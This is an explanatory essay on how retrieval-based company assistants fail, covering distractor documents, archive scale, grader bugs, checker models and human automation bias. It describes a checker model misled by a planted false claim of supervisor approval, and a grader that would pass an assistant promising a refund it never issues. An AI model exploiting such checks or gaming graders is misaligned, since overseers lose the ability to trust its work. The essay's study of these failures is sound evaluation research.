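Mei Davis's assistant can detect that the staff notice contradicts the help page only if its search returns both. Searches fail in three ways. Suppose the shop has told staff to refund any customer whose 500 ml steel bottle came with a lid from a faulty batch. If the search misses this notice, the assistant treats a leak as an ordinary complaint. The search may also return the notice along with irrelevant pages about gift wrapping and staff parking, which the assistant has to ignore. Or it may return a similar but wrong document, such as a notice about the 750 ml version of the same bottle.

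Researchers measure the first fault with recall at k, the share of the needed documents that appear among the top k results:

recall@k = needed documents in the top k ÷ all needed documents

Suppose Davis's case needs two documents, the batch notice and the rule on refund methods. The search ranks them fourth and seventh, so recall@5 is 50% and recall@10 is 100%. But it ranks the notice for the 750 ml bottle first. That notice is worded almost the same as the batch notice, but offers customers a new lid instead of a refund. The assistant follows it and offers Davis a lid. This answer is wrong even though the search found both of the needed documents and no two documents contradict each other, since each notice is correct for its own bottle.

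An answer can also be right when recall is low. Sun and colleagues point out that a document outside the gold list may repeat the fact needed to answer the question. A test therefore needs to score the search and the answer separately.

### Random documents and close ones

The easiest way to test an assistant against noise is to add random documents, but real search errors are seldom random. Searches rank documents by similarity to the question, so the wrong documents they return tend to resemble the right one. In a company, these documents concern the same projects, products and people. *On The Intrinsic Knowledge Retrieval Scaling Challenge* (Rahmfeld and Sun, 2026) gives the example of an archive about cloud computing. Adding 100,000 documents about soccer would hardly affect a search for a technical term, but adding 100,000 more about cloud computing would make the right document much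 harder to find.

In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues reported the confusing result that adding random documents to a prompt could raise a model's accuracy by up to about 35%. They used real questions from Google searches and a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Each prompt contained the passage with the answer, plus a varying number of random ones. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and had to copy out an answer of at most five tokens or reply "NO-RES" if they found none. The software cut off every reply at 15 tokens.

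*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) first repeated the experiment and found the same pattern. Llama 2 answered 56.5% of questions correctly when given only the right passage and 58.7% with 14 random passages added. The random passages helped only when the right passage came last, next to the question. When it came first, they lowered accuracy to 35.5%.

They then changed the settings one at a time. The table shows Llama 3's results when the correct passage was always next to the question.

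| Settings (each row adds one change) | Right passage alone | With 14 random passages | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.6% | 67.9% | +53.3 |
| Prompt in the model's chat format | 67.5% | 35.2% | −32.4 |
| Limit of 100 tokens instead of 15 | 77.7% | 80.8% | +3.0 |
| Instruction without the five-token rule or "NO-RES" | 87.0% | 85.1% | −2.0 |

The large gain in the first row comes from a fault in the baseline. Given only the right passage, Llama 3 usually wrote a row of underscores instead of an answer, and it did so less often when the prompt was longer. In the second row, the 15-token limit cut off many of the model's replies, more often with the longer prompt. With all the changes in place, the five models that Mazuryk and colleagues tested lost between 0.2 and 2.6 points when they received 14 random passages. The effect didn't vanish completely, because one model, Qwen2.5,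 still gained about 2 points under a second wording of the instruction.

The results therefore depended on the model, the chat format, the length limit, the wording of the instruction and the position of the right passage, but not on numerical precision. Mazuryk and colleagues had suspected that compressing the models to 4 bits caused the effect, but it persisted without compression. A company that wants to know how noise affects its assistant should test it with the prompt and length limit it will use at work.

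The 2024 paper also reported that adding passages that are similar to the question but don't contain the answer lowers accuracy. Mazuryk and colleagues confirmed this, but only under the original settings, which had distorted the results for random passages. In their tests, a single similar passage cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56.5% to 42.8%, and ten cut it to 37.1%.

### Topical distractors in long documents

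*MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026) used newer models to compare the two kinds of distractor directly. The test had 270 human-written questions about 85 long PDFs, such as manuals, financial reports and academic papers. The model received the right document alone or with two or four others. For topical distractors, Luo and colleagues searched for real documents on the same subject, then checked by model and by hand that they didn't contain the answer. The random distractors for one question were topical distractors for other questions, so both kinds were of similar length, 10 to 40 pages. An LLM judge graded the answers.

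| Documents in the prompt | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right document only | 76.3% | 73.3% | 74.4% |
| Plus 2 random | 76.7% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Plus 2 topical | 73.7% | 71.1% | 73.3% |
| Plus 4 random | 74.8% | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Plus 4 topical | 70.7% | 72.6% | 68.2% |

Topical distractors hurt GPT-5 mini's performance more than random ones did, by 3.0 points with two documents and 4.1 with four. The difference was statistically significant when Luo and colleagues combined the two sizes (p = 0.016). The results for the other models are less clear. Topical distractors were worse in only four of the six comparisons in the table, and Gemini's performance barely dropped in any condition.

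These are small effects from a single run of each test, and 4.1 points is only 11 questions. The topical documents were also longer than the random ones, by about 11% of the total text with two documents and 6% with four, which could account for part of the difference. But Luo and colleagues excluded near-copies of the right document. Company archives contain many of these, such as the two bottle notices, so topical noise may do more harm in a workplace than it did in these tests.

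*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven models from 2025 and eleven existing tests, including τ-bench, reports much larger losses. On the retail tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.8% normally, 70.4% with a random document in the prompt and 25.2% with a close distractor. But a language model had written each close distractor specifically for the task. Real archives contain few such documents, so the 25.2% is probably closer to a worst case than to typical performance.

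### Where irrelevant material does no harm

Noise matters most when the assistant depends on its documents. In *URAG*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this with eight retrieval methods, seven of them built on small Llama models. Each time a method retrieved ten documents, they added ten irrelevant ones. They did this for three kinds of multiple-choice question: completing a simple Python function, choosing the message that describes a change to a program, and checking a claim made in a conversation. The table gives the accuracy of the simplest method, which searches once and then answers.

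| Task | No search | Normal search | With 10 irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple coding | 88% | 86% | 85% |
| Describing a code change | 21% | 76% | 22% |
| Checking a claim | 47% | 72% | 47% |

The model could already write Python well enough to do the coding task, so neither the search nor the noise made much difference. On the other two tasks, the irrelevant documents removed almost all the benefit of searching. The other Llama-based methods showed the same pattern. They lost 16 to 60 points on code changes and 12 to 29 on claims, but their coding scores changed by two points at most.

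Accuracy fell almost exactly to the level without a search, which is suspicious. At least one of the methods cuts the retrieved text off at 4,000 tokens, so the irrelevant documents may have pushed useful ones out of the prompt instead of distracting the model. There were also only 82 code-change questions. Still, the comparison suggests that a noise test full of general questions would make Davis's assistant look more robust than it is. The assistant can explain what a refund is without any documents, but it needs them to know about a faulty batch of lids.

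The model became less certain as its accuracy fell. Nguyen and colleagues measured how many of the answer options it had to keep to include the right one about 90% of the time. For code changes, that number rose from about 2.5 to 4.5. A company could use this measure to decide when the assistant should ask an employee for help.

### Three ways of searching one archive

EnterpriseRAG-Bench tests all three faults in an archive whose documents resemble each other about as closely as a real company's do. Sun and colleagues compared keyword search and vector search with an agent that used shell commands to list, search and open files. The two search methods each returned ten documents, while the agent had ten minutes and could return any number. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in every case.

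| Average over the test | Keyword | Vector | Shell agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |
| Required facts included | 56.0% | 42.9% | 61.1% |
| Recall of needed documents | 68.4% | 46.0% | 55.8% |
| Unhelpful documents returned | 9.0 | 9.3 | 2.0 |

The most common fault seems to be a missing document. The share of correct answers is close to recall for all three systems, as one would expect if GPT-5.4 usually answers correctly when it has the document and usually fails when it doesn't. The nine unhelpful documents in each keyword search can't have caused errors very often. Most questions need only one document, so a search that always returns ten will return about nine unhelpful ones even when it works perfectly.

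Vector search did worse than keyword search even on the 125 questions designed to suit it, answering 32.8% correctly compared with 44.8%. These questions describe things indirectly and share few words with the relevant document. Sun and colleagues suggest that embedding models are trained mainly on public web pages and represent a company's project names and abbreviations poorly. If so, results on public tests are a poor guide to which search method a company should buy.

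Close but wrong documents are the main difficulty in another 30 questions. Several documents are relevant to each question, but a detail such as a date or a customer leaves only one right answer. Keyword search found 85.0% of the documents needed for these questions, and the model answered 76.7% of the questions correctly. Simple lookups had no such shortfall, as the share of correct answers was slightly higher than recall. The shortfall of about 8 points fits the example of the two bottle notices, but it amounts to only two or three wrong answers.

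All three systems scored 100% on the 20 questions whose answer was not in the archive, meaning the model reported the absence instead of inventing an answer. Twenty questions can't establish that it always does so, since a system that fails one time in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time. The model may also receive much the same search results when the search misses a document as when the document doesn't exist. "I found no notice about faulty lids" is a careful reply in both cases, but Davis loses her refund if the notice exists.

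### What a small pilot hides

Companies often try out an assistant on a few folders before they connect it to everything. Sun and colleagues measured how recall changes between those two stages by testing samples of the archive, from 5,000 documents up to the full set of about 512,000. For the 300 questions that need only one document, Rahmfeld and Sun report that recall@10 fell from 85% to 56% for keyword search and from 81% to 41% for vector search.

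They explain the fall with a short calculation. Let p be the probability that a randomly chosen document outranks the right one for a given question. In an archive of N documents, the right one's expected rank is

1 + N × p

Suppose one document in 10,000 outranks the notice about Davis's lid. In a pilot with 5,000 documents, the notice's expected rank is 1.5, so it easily makes the top ten. In an archive of 500,000, with the same search software, its expected rank is 51, and the assistant doesn't receive it.

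Recall therefore depends on k divided by N, if the new documents resemble the old ones. The right document is about as likely to rank in the top ten of 500,000 documents as to rank first among 50,000. A company can therefore forecast recall@10 for its whole archive by indexing a random tenth of it and measuring how often the right document ranks first. Recall@10 measured on the sample would be too high.

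Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, measured how the effect carries over to the answers, using the same archive and the same 500 questions but a different model, Qwen3.6-27B. Their smallest collection had 1,144 documents, including every needed document and 425 distractors chosen to be confusing, many of them about the right subject but with the wrong version, date or decision. They then added ordinary documents in stages. An answer's score is the share of required facts it includes, or zero if it is incorrect.

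| Documents | Keyword | Vector | File-searching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 74.7% | 58.1% | 77.4% |
| 6,980 | 70.1% | 51.0% | 69.9% |
| 42,587 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 58.9% |
| 131,876 | 55.2% | 36.0% | 50.9% |
| 511,959 | 50.5% | 29.9% | 30.7% |

A pilot on the smallest collection would have overestimated every system by at least 24 points and might have led the company to buy the wrong one. The agent was slightly ahead on that collection, though within the margin of error, but almost 20 points behind keyword search on the full archive. This was partly because it was limited to 80 model calls per question and ran out on 31% of questions in the full archive. But its accuracy also fell on the questions it finished within the limit.

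The pilot would also have hidden the cause of failure. With 1,144 documents, keyword search found 90.3% of those needed. Staff who reviewed the wrong answers would have concluded that the search was fine and might have spent time rewriting the prompt. A real pilot would probably be easier still, because a few copied folders wouldn't include 425 chosen distractors. Adding unrelated documents wouldn't make it harder, since they rarely compete with the right one in the search results.

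The fall is likely to be gentler in practice, for two reasons. First, documents on different subjects are more alike in this archive than in Onyx's real one, so each added document probably does more harm than it would in a real company. Second, the experiments use the same questions throughout, whereas at work a larger archive lets the assistant answer questions that the pilot's documents didn't cover. A small pilot understates the assistant's usefulness in that respect.

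### Stronger models and repeated searches

Some developers expect better models to make most of this irrelevant, because a strong model can ignore unhelpful documents and an agent that finds nothing useful can search again using different words. Good evidence supports both points. The distractors in MUDDLE barely hurt Gemini 3.5 Flash's performance. *AgenticRAG* (2026) gives a model tools to search, open and summarise documents repeatedly. On BRIGHT, a test whose questions require reasoning to find the right source, this system ranked the right document first 49.6% of the time, 21.8 percentage points more than the best vector search. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, it answered 92% correctly, within two points of its score when given the right material directly.

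Repeated searching can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *RouteDRAG*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared an agent that could search repeatedly with a system that searched once, on two tests that use long documents with tables and figures. The agent corrected wrong answers on 3.09% of questions in one test and 6.69% in the other, but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 2.09% and 3.57%. Its net gains were 1.00 and 3.12 points, and it used 65% and 81% more tokens. Lee and colleagues found that agents beat plain models on clean tasks but did worse on noisy ones, and that accuracy fell as the models reasoned for longer. However, their distractors came with the question, so the agent couldn't remove them by searching again, and the models they tested are now out of date.

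The file-searching agent's collapse in the full archive is the most serious evidence against the optimistic view, but it may be partly due to the model the agent used. Sun and colleagues' shell agent, which used the stronger GPT-5.4, scored 8 points lower than keyword search on correct answers but higher on required facts. The two studies scored answers differently and set different limits on the agent, so this comparison is only suggestive.

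An agent's search method probably matters as much as its capability. Both of these agents browsed files without a ranked index. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents work best after a ranked search has narrowed the candidates, not as a replacement for one. *SAG2* (2026) supports this. Its system starts with a keyword search and then has a model judge the candidates, and its lead over keyword search alone widened as the same archive grew.

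Even a good assistant needs a reason to search again. If the first search returns nothing about lids, the assistant can try "leak" or "faulty batch". If the first search returns the notice about the 750 ml bottle, the assistant has what looks like a complete answer, and it will offer Davis a new lid unless it checks the size of the bottle she ordered.

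## Verification failures: when automatic and human checks miss errors

An assistant that has read the notice for the wrong bottle offers Mei Davis a new lid when she should get a refund. The employee who has to approve the offer can catch the mistake if she opens the order and sees that Davis bought the 500 ml bottle. If she approves the offer without looking, the check has passed a wrong output, which is called a false acceptance. The opposite error, a false rejection, would happen if the assistant correctly recommended a refund and the employee turned it down.

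In a test, a grader decides whether a run counts as a success. At work, a reviewer, who may be a person or a program, decides whether an output takes effect. If the assistant offers Davis a lid when she should get her money back, a grader that misses the error will score the assistant too high, and a reviewer who misses it will leave Davis without her refund.

Suppose an assistant's true success rate is s, and the grader accepts a share a of the wrong outputs and rejects a share r of the right ones. The score is then

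s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a

If a grader accepts 10% of failed runs (a) and rejects 5% of successful ones (r), an assistant with a true success rate of 60% scores 61%. The score is close to the true rate because the errors nearly cancel out, even though the grader marked 7% of runs wrongly. An assistant with a true rate of 90% scores 86.5%, so the measured gap between the two assistants is 25.5 points instead of 30.

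### Why tests favour answers that are easy to check

Designers of tests that run thousands of times need a cheap, consistent grader, so they choose tasks that a program can mark. In τ-bench, the program mainly compares the final database with the expected one. This works well for checking whether a refund was issued but misses most of what the assistant says. In a task where the right response is to change nothing, an assistant could promise the customer a refund, never issue it, and still pass.

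Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, describe a similar weakness in tests of medical AI. Many of these tests give the model a complete case history and accept one answer from a fixed list. A real patient with a headache may not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, which can signal bleeding around the brain, so the model should ask. They cite a test of 4,249 treatment decisions in which 76.6% of the models' errors were failures to recommend something the patient needed.

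A grader can mark an omission only if the test's author thought to list the missing step. A human reviewer has trouble with omissions too, because nothing on the screen is wrong. If Davis's assistant never asks which bottle she has, its polite offer of a new lid still looks complete. Tests with easily checked answers therefore probably contain too many errors that an employee would catch anyway and too few that she would miss.

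### Testing the grader

A grader is software and can have bugs, but few people test it, because its verdict defines what counts as success. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) tested τ-bench's grader by writing 21 faulty versions of its code. Some pass every run, some ignore the database, and in others the verdict on one run depends on which runs came before it. Chen tried each version in τ-bench's retail and airline tests and in a small invented test, for a total of 63 combinations. In six of them, Chen could not show that the fault changed the grader's behaviour.

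Eight automatic checks then tested for the faults. Five checked whether grading gave repeatable verdicts and left the database unchanged. The other three used runs with a known result. A run that achieved nothing had to fail, while the gold answer and a version of it with an acceptable spelling variation both had to pass.

The checks detected 54 of the 57 faults that were shown to change the grader's behaviour, and 56 of all 63 faults. They raised no alarm on a sound grader. The three misses among the 57 were the same fault, a grader that hides its own error messages, which was missed once in each of the three tests. A simpler set of checks, which Chen assembled from parts of the full set, found only 34 of the 57.

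These rates apply only to faults that Chen thought to plant. For example, none of the eight checks detects that τ-bench accepts a required figure even inside a longer number. If the required figure is "54.04", an assistant that quoted Davis $154.04 would pass. Chen also tried to apply the checks to an unrelated benchmark but couldn't, because outside software could not reconstruct its correct final state.

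The audit exposed a large error in Chen's own results. τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out the gold answer in it, and it doesn't undo this afterwards. The first grade is unaffected because the grader has already recorded the state the assistant left. But Chen's software graded each run again after the conversation ended, which compared the gold answer with itself, so an assistant that did nothing except say goodbye passed the database check.

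Chen corrected the scores by replaying the recorded tool calls from 4,320 retail runs on a clean database. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The faulty procedure had passed 1,244 failed runs, or 83% of all failures, and had failed no successful runs.

| Model | Faulty score | Corrected score | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 33.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 24.5 |
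| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 33.1 |

The scores fell by different amounts, which moved DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from first place to third. It had originally led Qwen3.7-Plus by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, but after the correction it trailed by 8.8 points, a statistically significant difference.

Scores from τ-bench's own software don't have this fault, since the software uses only the first grade. However, the same grading code can mislead people who read the logs. Chen cites another user's report that in 65.3% of the 2,334 airline records in a public archive, the gold answer's tool calls appear after the assistant's own, as if the assistant had made them.

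Graders can also score an assistant too low. The faulty airline tasks that Kirgis and colleagues identified, some of which had disputed gold answers, mostly lowered scores. A company can't assume it knows which way a grader's mistakes skew the results, but it can copy Chen's simplest checks in an afternoon by putting a few blank runs and a few perfect ones through the grader.

### A second model as reviewer

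A language model can also review an assistant's actions before they take effect. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system in which a second model sits between the assistant and the company's software. Whenever the assistant tries to change something, such as a booking, the second model reads the conversation, the company's policy and a checklist for that type of action, which a language model wrote from the policy. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either allows the action or blocks it and sends the assistant a short message about what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation.

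Kang and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench four times, using the same model as both assistant and checker. The assistant should refuse the request in 24 of the tasks and carry out an action in the other 26. A task counts as passed only if all four runs succeed.

| Assistant | Without checker | With checker | Refusal tasks passed (of 24) | Action tasks passed (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
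| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

The gains of 6 to 12 points come almost entirely from the refusal tasks. The checker stopped the assistant from doing things it shouldn't, but rarely helped with requests the assistant should have granted. The gains amount to only three to six tasks per model, so chance could explain some of the individual results, though the combined result for the three models is statistically significant. On each of τ²-bench's retail and telecom tests, GPT-5.4 gained one task out of 114.

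The checker blocked 44% of the changes that GPT-5.4 attempted, and conversations in the action tasks grew from an average of 19 turns to about 23. Many of these blocks did no lasting harm, because the assistant could supply what was missing and try again. The assistant cannot do this when an employee rejects a correct recommendation without giving a reason.

Kang and colleagues also explain why a checker needs to read the conversation. Suppose the assistant calls the tool that refunds $54.04 to Davis's credit card. The policy allows this only if she has agreed to the details, but the tool call is identical whether or not she has. A checker given only the call must return the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. By their count, 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups.

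Kang and colleagues tested a version of the checker without the checklist. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26% of runs on action tasks when this checker could read the dialogue, but in none of 104 runs when the dialogue was hidden. An earlier guard made of fixed code, which receives only the tool call, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 14 points.

A checker that reads the same documents as the assistant can make the same mistake. A checker with the same search results as Davis's assistant would compare the offer of a new lid with the notice for the wrong bottle and find that the offer complies. The airline test can't reveal this problem, because both models receive the whole policy and neither has to search.

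The shared conversation can also be misleading. When Kang and colleagues added a false claim that a supervisor had approved the request, GPT-5.4 with the checker passed 21 of the 24 refusal tasks instead of all 24. The difference is small but consistent with the claim sometimes misleading both models. A sensible design would probably give the checker the conversation but have it look up the facts itself, for example by opening Davis's order and searching for notices using different search terms.

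Whether the checker and the assistant share a model seems to matter less. The checker helped even though it was the same model as the assistant. It also helped more than self-checking, in which the assistant reviewed its own planned action using the same policy and checklist. The checker raised GPT-5.4's score by 12 points and self-checking raised it by 4, though that difference is only four tasks.

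### Automation bias

People who review a machine's output sometimes accept wrong answers and sometimes reject right ones. Automation bias leads to false acceptances. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice even when it is right, leads to false rejections.

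The International AI Safety Report illustrates automation bias with *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment on 2,784 online workers in the United States. Participants saw tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports, each with a value "according to the AI" above it, and decided whether that value was correct. The researchers had chosen the values themselves to control the errors. After three opening tables, each participant saw seven more, four of which came with a wrong value.

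Half of the participants had to correct any value they rejected. As the researchers expected, this extra work led these participants to miss more errors. But they also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% compared with 66% for the others. The International AI Safety Report mentions only the missed errors, which makes the extra work look more harmful than it was.

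Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, and neither did making the AI's first three values all right or all wrong. Participants with a less favourable view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.

The type of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of the values with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or year, but just 31% of the errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for which figures count. If the same pattern holds at Davis's shop, an employee will usually notice a refund of $64.04 for a $54.04 bottle but will often miss a misapplied rule about defects.

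People can reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. In the experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and then saw advice, sometimes from an AI system, that could contradict it. Members of the American public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US military academy West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. The cadets' training may have protected them against bad advice, but it doesn't seem to have made them more willing to accept good advice.

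Reviewers also form a general view of how reliable a tool is. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) studied this with 577 people, who watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, which would earn them $0.50 if the tool succeeded.

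The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, but the difference was small and not statistically significant.

The bids also fell less than the tool's record would justify. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid about $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five, a fall of 20 cents. Anthis and colleagues observed a fall of 6 cents. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their ability to do so. Nobody had to find an error, so the experiment is evidence about willingness to use a tool, not about checking.

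*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 1,503 Americans to examine how people check AI output outside experiments. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do. A quarter compare the output with other sources, such as a web search. The answers are self-reported and date from May 2025, and many respondents use AI only in private life, so the share who check carefully at work could be quite different.

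The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentages. People check when a task is important, when they are responsible for the result, or when a mistake would embarrass them. They skip checking when they are in a hurry, and some said it defeats the purpose of using AI. Some checked at first but stopped once they trusted the tool. An assistant that performs well for a month may therefore get less scrutiny in the second month, when the shop is beginning to rely on it.

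Another 11% said they check when something looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that an error that is hard to spot never prompts a check. A $5,404 refund for a water bottle would make anyone check, but an offer of a new lid wouldn't.

### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence on reviewers at work comes from 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Their owner, Penda Health, employs mainly clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not doctors. From July to September 2024, clinicians could click a button to send their patient notes to GPT-4o and read its advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors later reviewed 1,469 of these visits. The study was retrospective and used existing records, although Sivanathan and colleagues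 call it prospective.

The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of the visits. In 115 visits (7.8%), it included something the panel considered harmful, most often an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these visits and partly in 42, a total of 67 (58%). (Sivanathan and colleagues report 59%, which seems to come from adding two rounded percentages.) Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcome as a result.

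Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their own notes. A later audit of the 37 most serious cases suggests that this was because they often left their notes unchanged, rather than because they preferred bad advice to good. Most of these cases involved omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician "adopts" such advice by changing nothing, whereas good advice has an effect only if she revises her notes. In 62% of all visits, the clinicians made no changes in response to the tool.

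The 58% and the 22% therefore can't be compared as measures of how willing clinicians were to follow advice. The 58% also doesn't show that the model caused the errors, since in cases like these the clinician made the mistake first and the model failed to catch it. The panel's judgements varied, and one member contributed ten of the 37 serious cases.

A newer version of the tool gave its advice automatically and showed a red alert when it found a serious problem. In a randomised trial at the same clinics, experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the experts considered 71.6% of those decisions unjustified. Since only about 4% of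 the alerts were unsafe, most of the unjustified decisions probably involved ignoring all or part of some good advice.

Neither result means the tool did more harm than good. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that across 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But a company that counts on its staff to reject the assistant's bad advice should also find out how much good advice they reject.

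### When two checks miss the same errors

Many companies use more than one check, but they can easily overestimate what the second one adds. Suppose Davis's shop has a checking model and an employee who each catch 80% of the assistant's errors. Out of 100 errors, the model lets 20 through. If the employee's misses are independent of the model's, she catches 80% of those 20, and four reach customers. If she misses exactly the same cases as the model, all 20 reach customers.

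Real checks usually fall somewhere in between. If each check misses a share m of the errors, the share that gets past both is

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With m at 20%, the result is 4% plus ρ times 16%, so a correlation of 0.5 lets 12% of the errors through. That is three times as many as the shop would expect from multiplying the two rates.

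Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose half of the assistant's errors are wrong digits and half are misapplied rules, and each reviewer catches 82% of the first kind and 31% of the second, as in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. Each reviewer then misses 43.5% of all errors. If their misses were independent overall, two reviewers would both miss 19% of errors. Even if their misses were independent only within each kind of error, they would both miss 25%, because most of the errors the first reviewer misses are misapplied rules, which the second reviewer usually misses too.

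Reviewers who see the same suggestion may make the same mistake because of it. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between such reviewers can therefore overstate the quality of their work. If two employees approve an offer of a new lid after reading the assistant's confident summary, their agreement is weak evidence that the offer is right.

The shop could measure what a second check adds by planting 100 known errors, then counting how many of the errors missed by the model are caught by the employee. It can also choose checks that tend to miss different errors. For example, a short program can compare every refund with the price in the order, so the employee can concentrate on whether the lid is a minor defect.

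### What a simulated review can measure

A simulated review is a good way to find out which errors people can catch, because every reviewer sees the same cases and the researchers know which ones contain errors. A company can use one to compare two screen designs, or find that its staff catch wrong amounts but not misapplied rules. If staff miss an error when they have plenty of time and no other work, they will probably also miss it on a busy afternoon.

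It is harder to learn how often staff will check the assistant's recommendations. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the screen displayed the question "Is this correct?" every time, and more than half of the seven scored values were wrong. At a shop whose assistant makes one mistake in 50 cases, an employee might approve dozens of good recommendations in a row while customers queue. She has much less reason to open each order than the participants in the experiment did, so a simulation like that one may overstate how many errors she would catch.

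Simulations can also make reviewers look worse than they are. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that tested for automation bias. Several that found it used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and all four studies that found no automation bias were of this kind. Online workers may accept suggestions because nothing depends on the answer, whereas an employee may have to explain a wrong refund to her manager. The lack of responsibility and the lack of time pressure therefore push the results in opposite directions, and a company can't tell from the simulation alone which effect is larger.

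There is less evidence about how to improve checking than about how it fails. One option is selective prediction, in which the system withholds its advice when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. Withholding advice reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a condition that the patient has. A shop that cares more about wrongly refused refunds than about wrongly granted ones should measure the two errors separately before it adopts this method.

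The checker that Kang and colleagues tested is another option, although most of its benefit was in airline tasks that called for a refusal. The small bonus that Beck and colleagues offered didn't help. Choosing reviewers who are sceptical of AI might help, but they would also reject more correct recommendations, and the experiment doesn't show that making existing staff more sceptical would make them more accurate.

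General warnings may not do much either. Most of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed already knew that AI makes mistakes. They disliked being reminded of it and preferred direct requests to check the results, and some wanted to be told exactly how to check. The survey did not measure whether they then caught more errors. Still, an instruction such as "compare the bottle size in the order with the size in the notice" gives the employee a specific check to make, and in Davis's case it would expose the mistake.

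## Simulated users and real people

The customer in a simulated shop is usually a language model, whereas the reviewers in a simulated review are real people. The way the model writes affects how hard the assistant's job is.

In τ-bench, the model that plays Mei Davis receives her instruction and a few general rules. Under these rules, which Liang Chen describes in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), the model should reveal information gradually, invent nothing, and end the conversation once it has met the goal in its instruction. The model decides how much Davis says at once, how clearly she says it, and how she reacts to the assistant's mistakes. It can't make her lose interest, because her wish to return the bottle is fixed in advance.

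Conversations published by Zhou and colleagues show how differently a person and a simulated user can behave in the same task. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. Asked for a name and postcode, a human participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and later wasn't sure which order the purifier was in. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences, volunteered that it had forgotten the order number, and finished in three turns. In an airline task, the assistant opened the wrong reservation. The human participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and asked for help finding the right one.

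### 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, giving 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models then played the same customers. The assistant was GPT-5.2 throughout.

The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time. It succeeded less often with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the instructions, not to greater realism.

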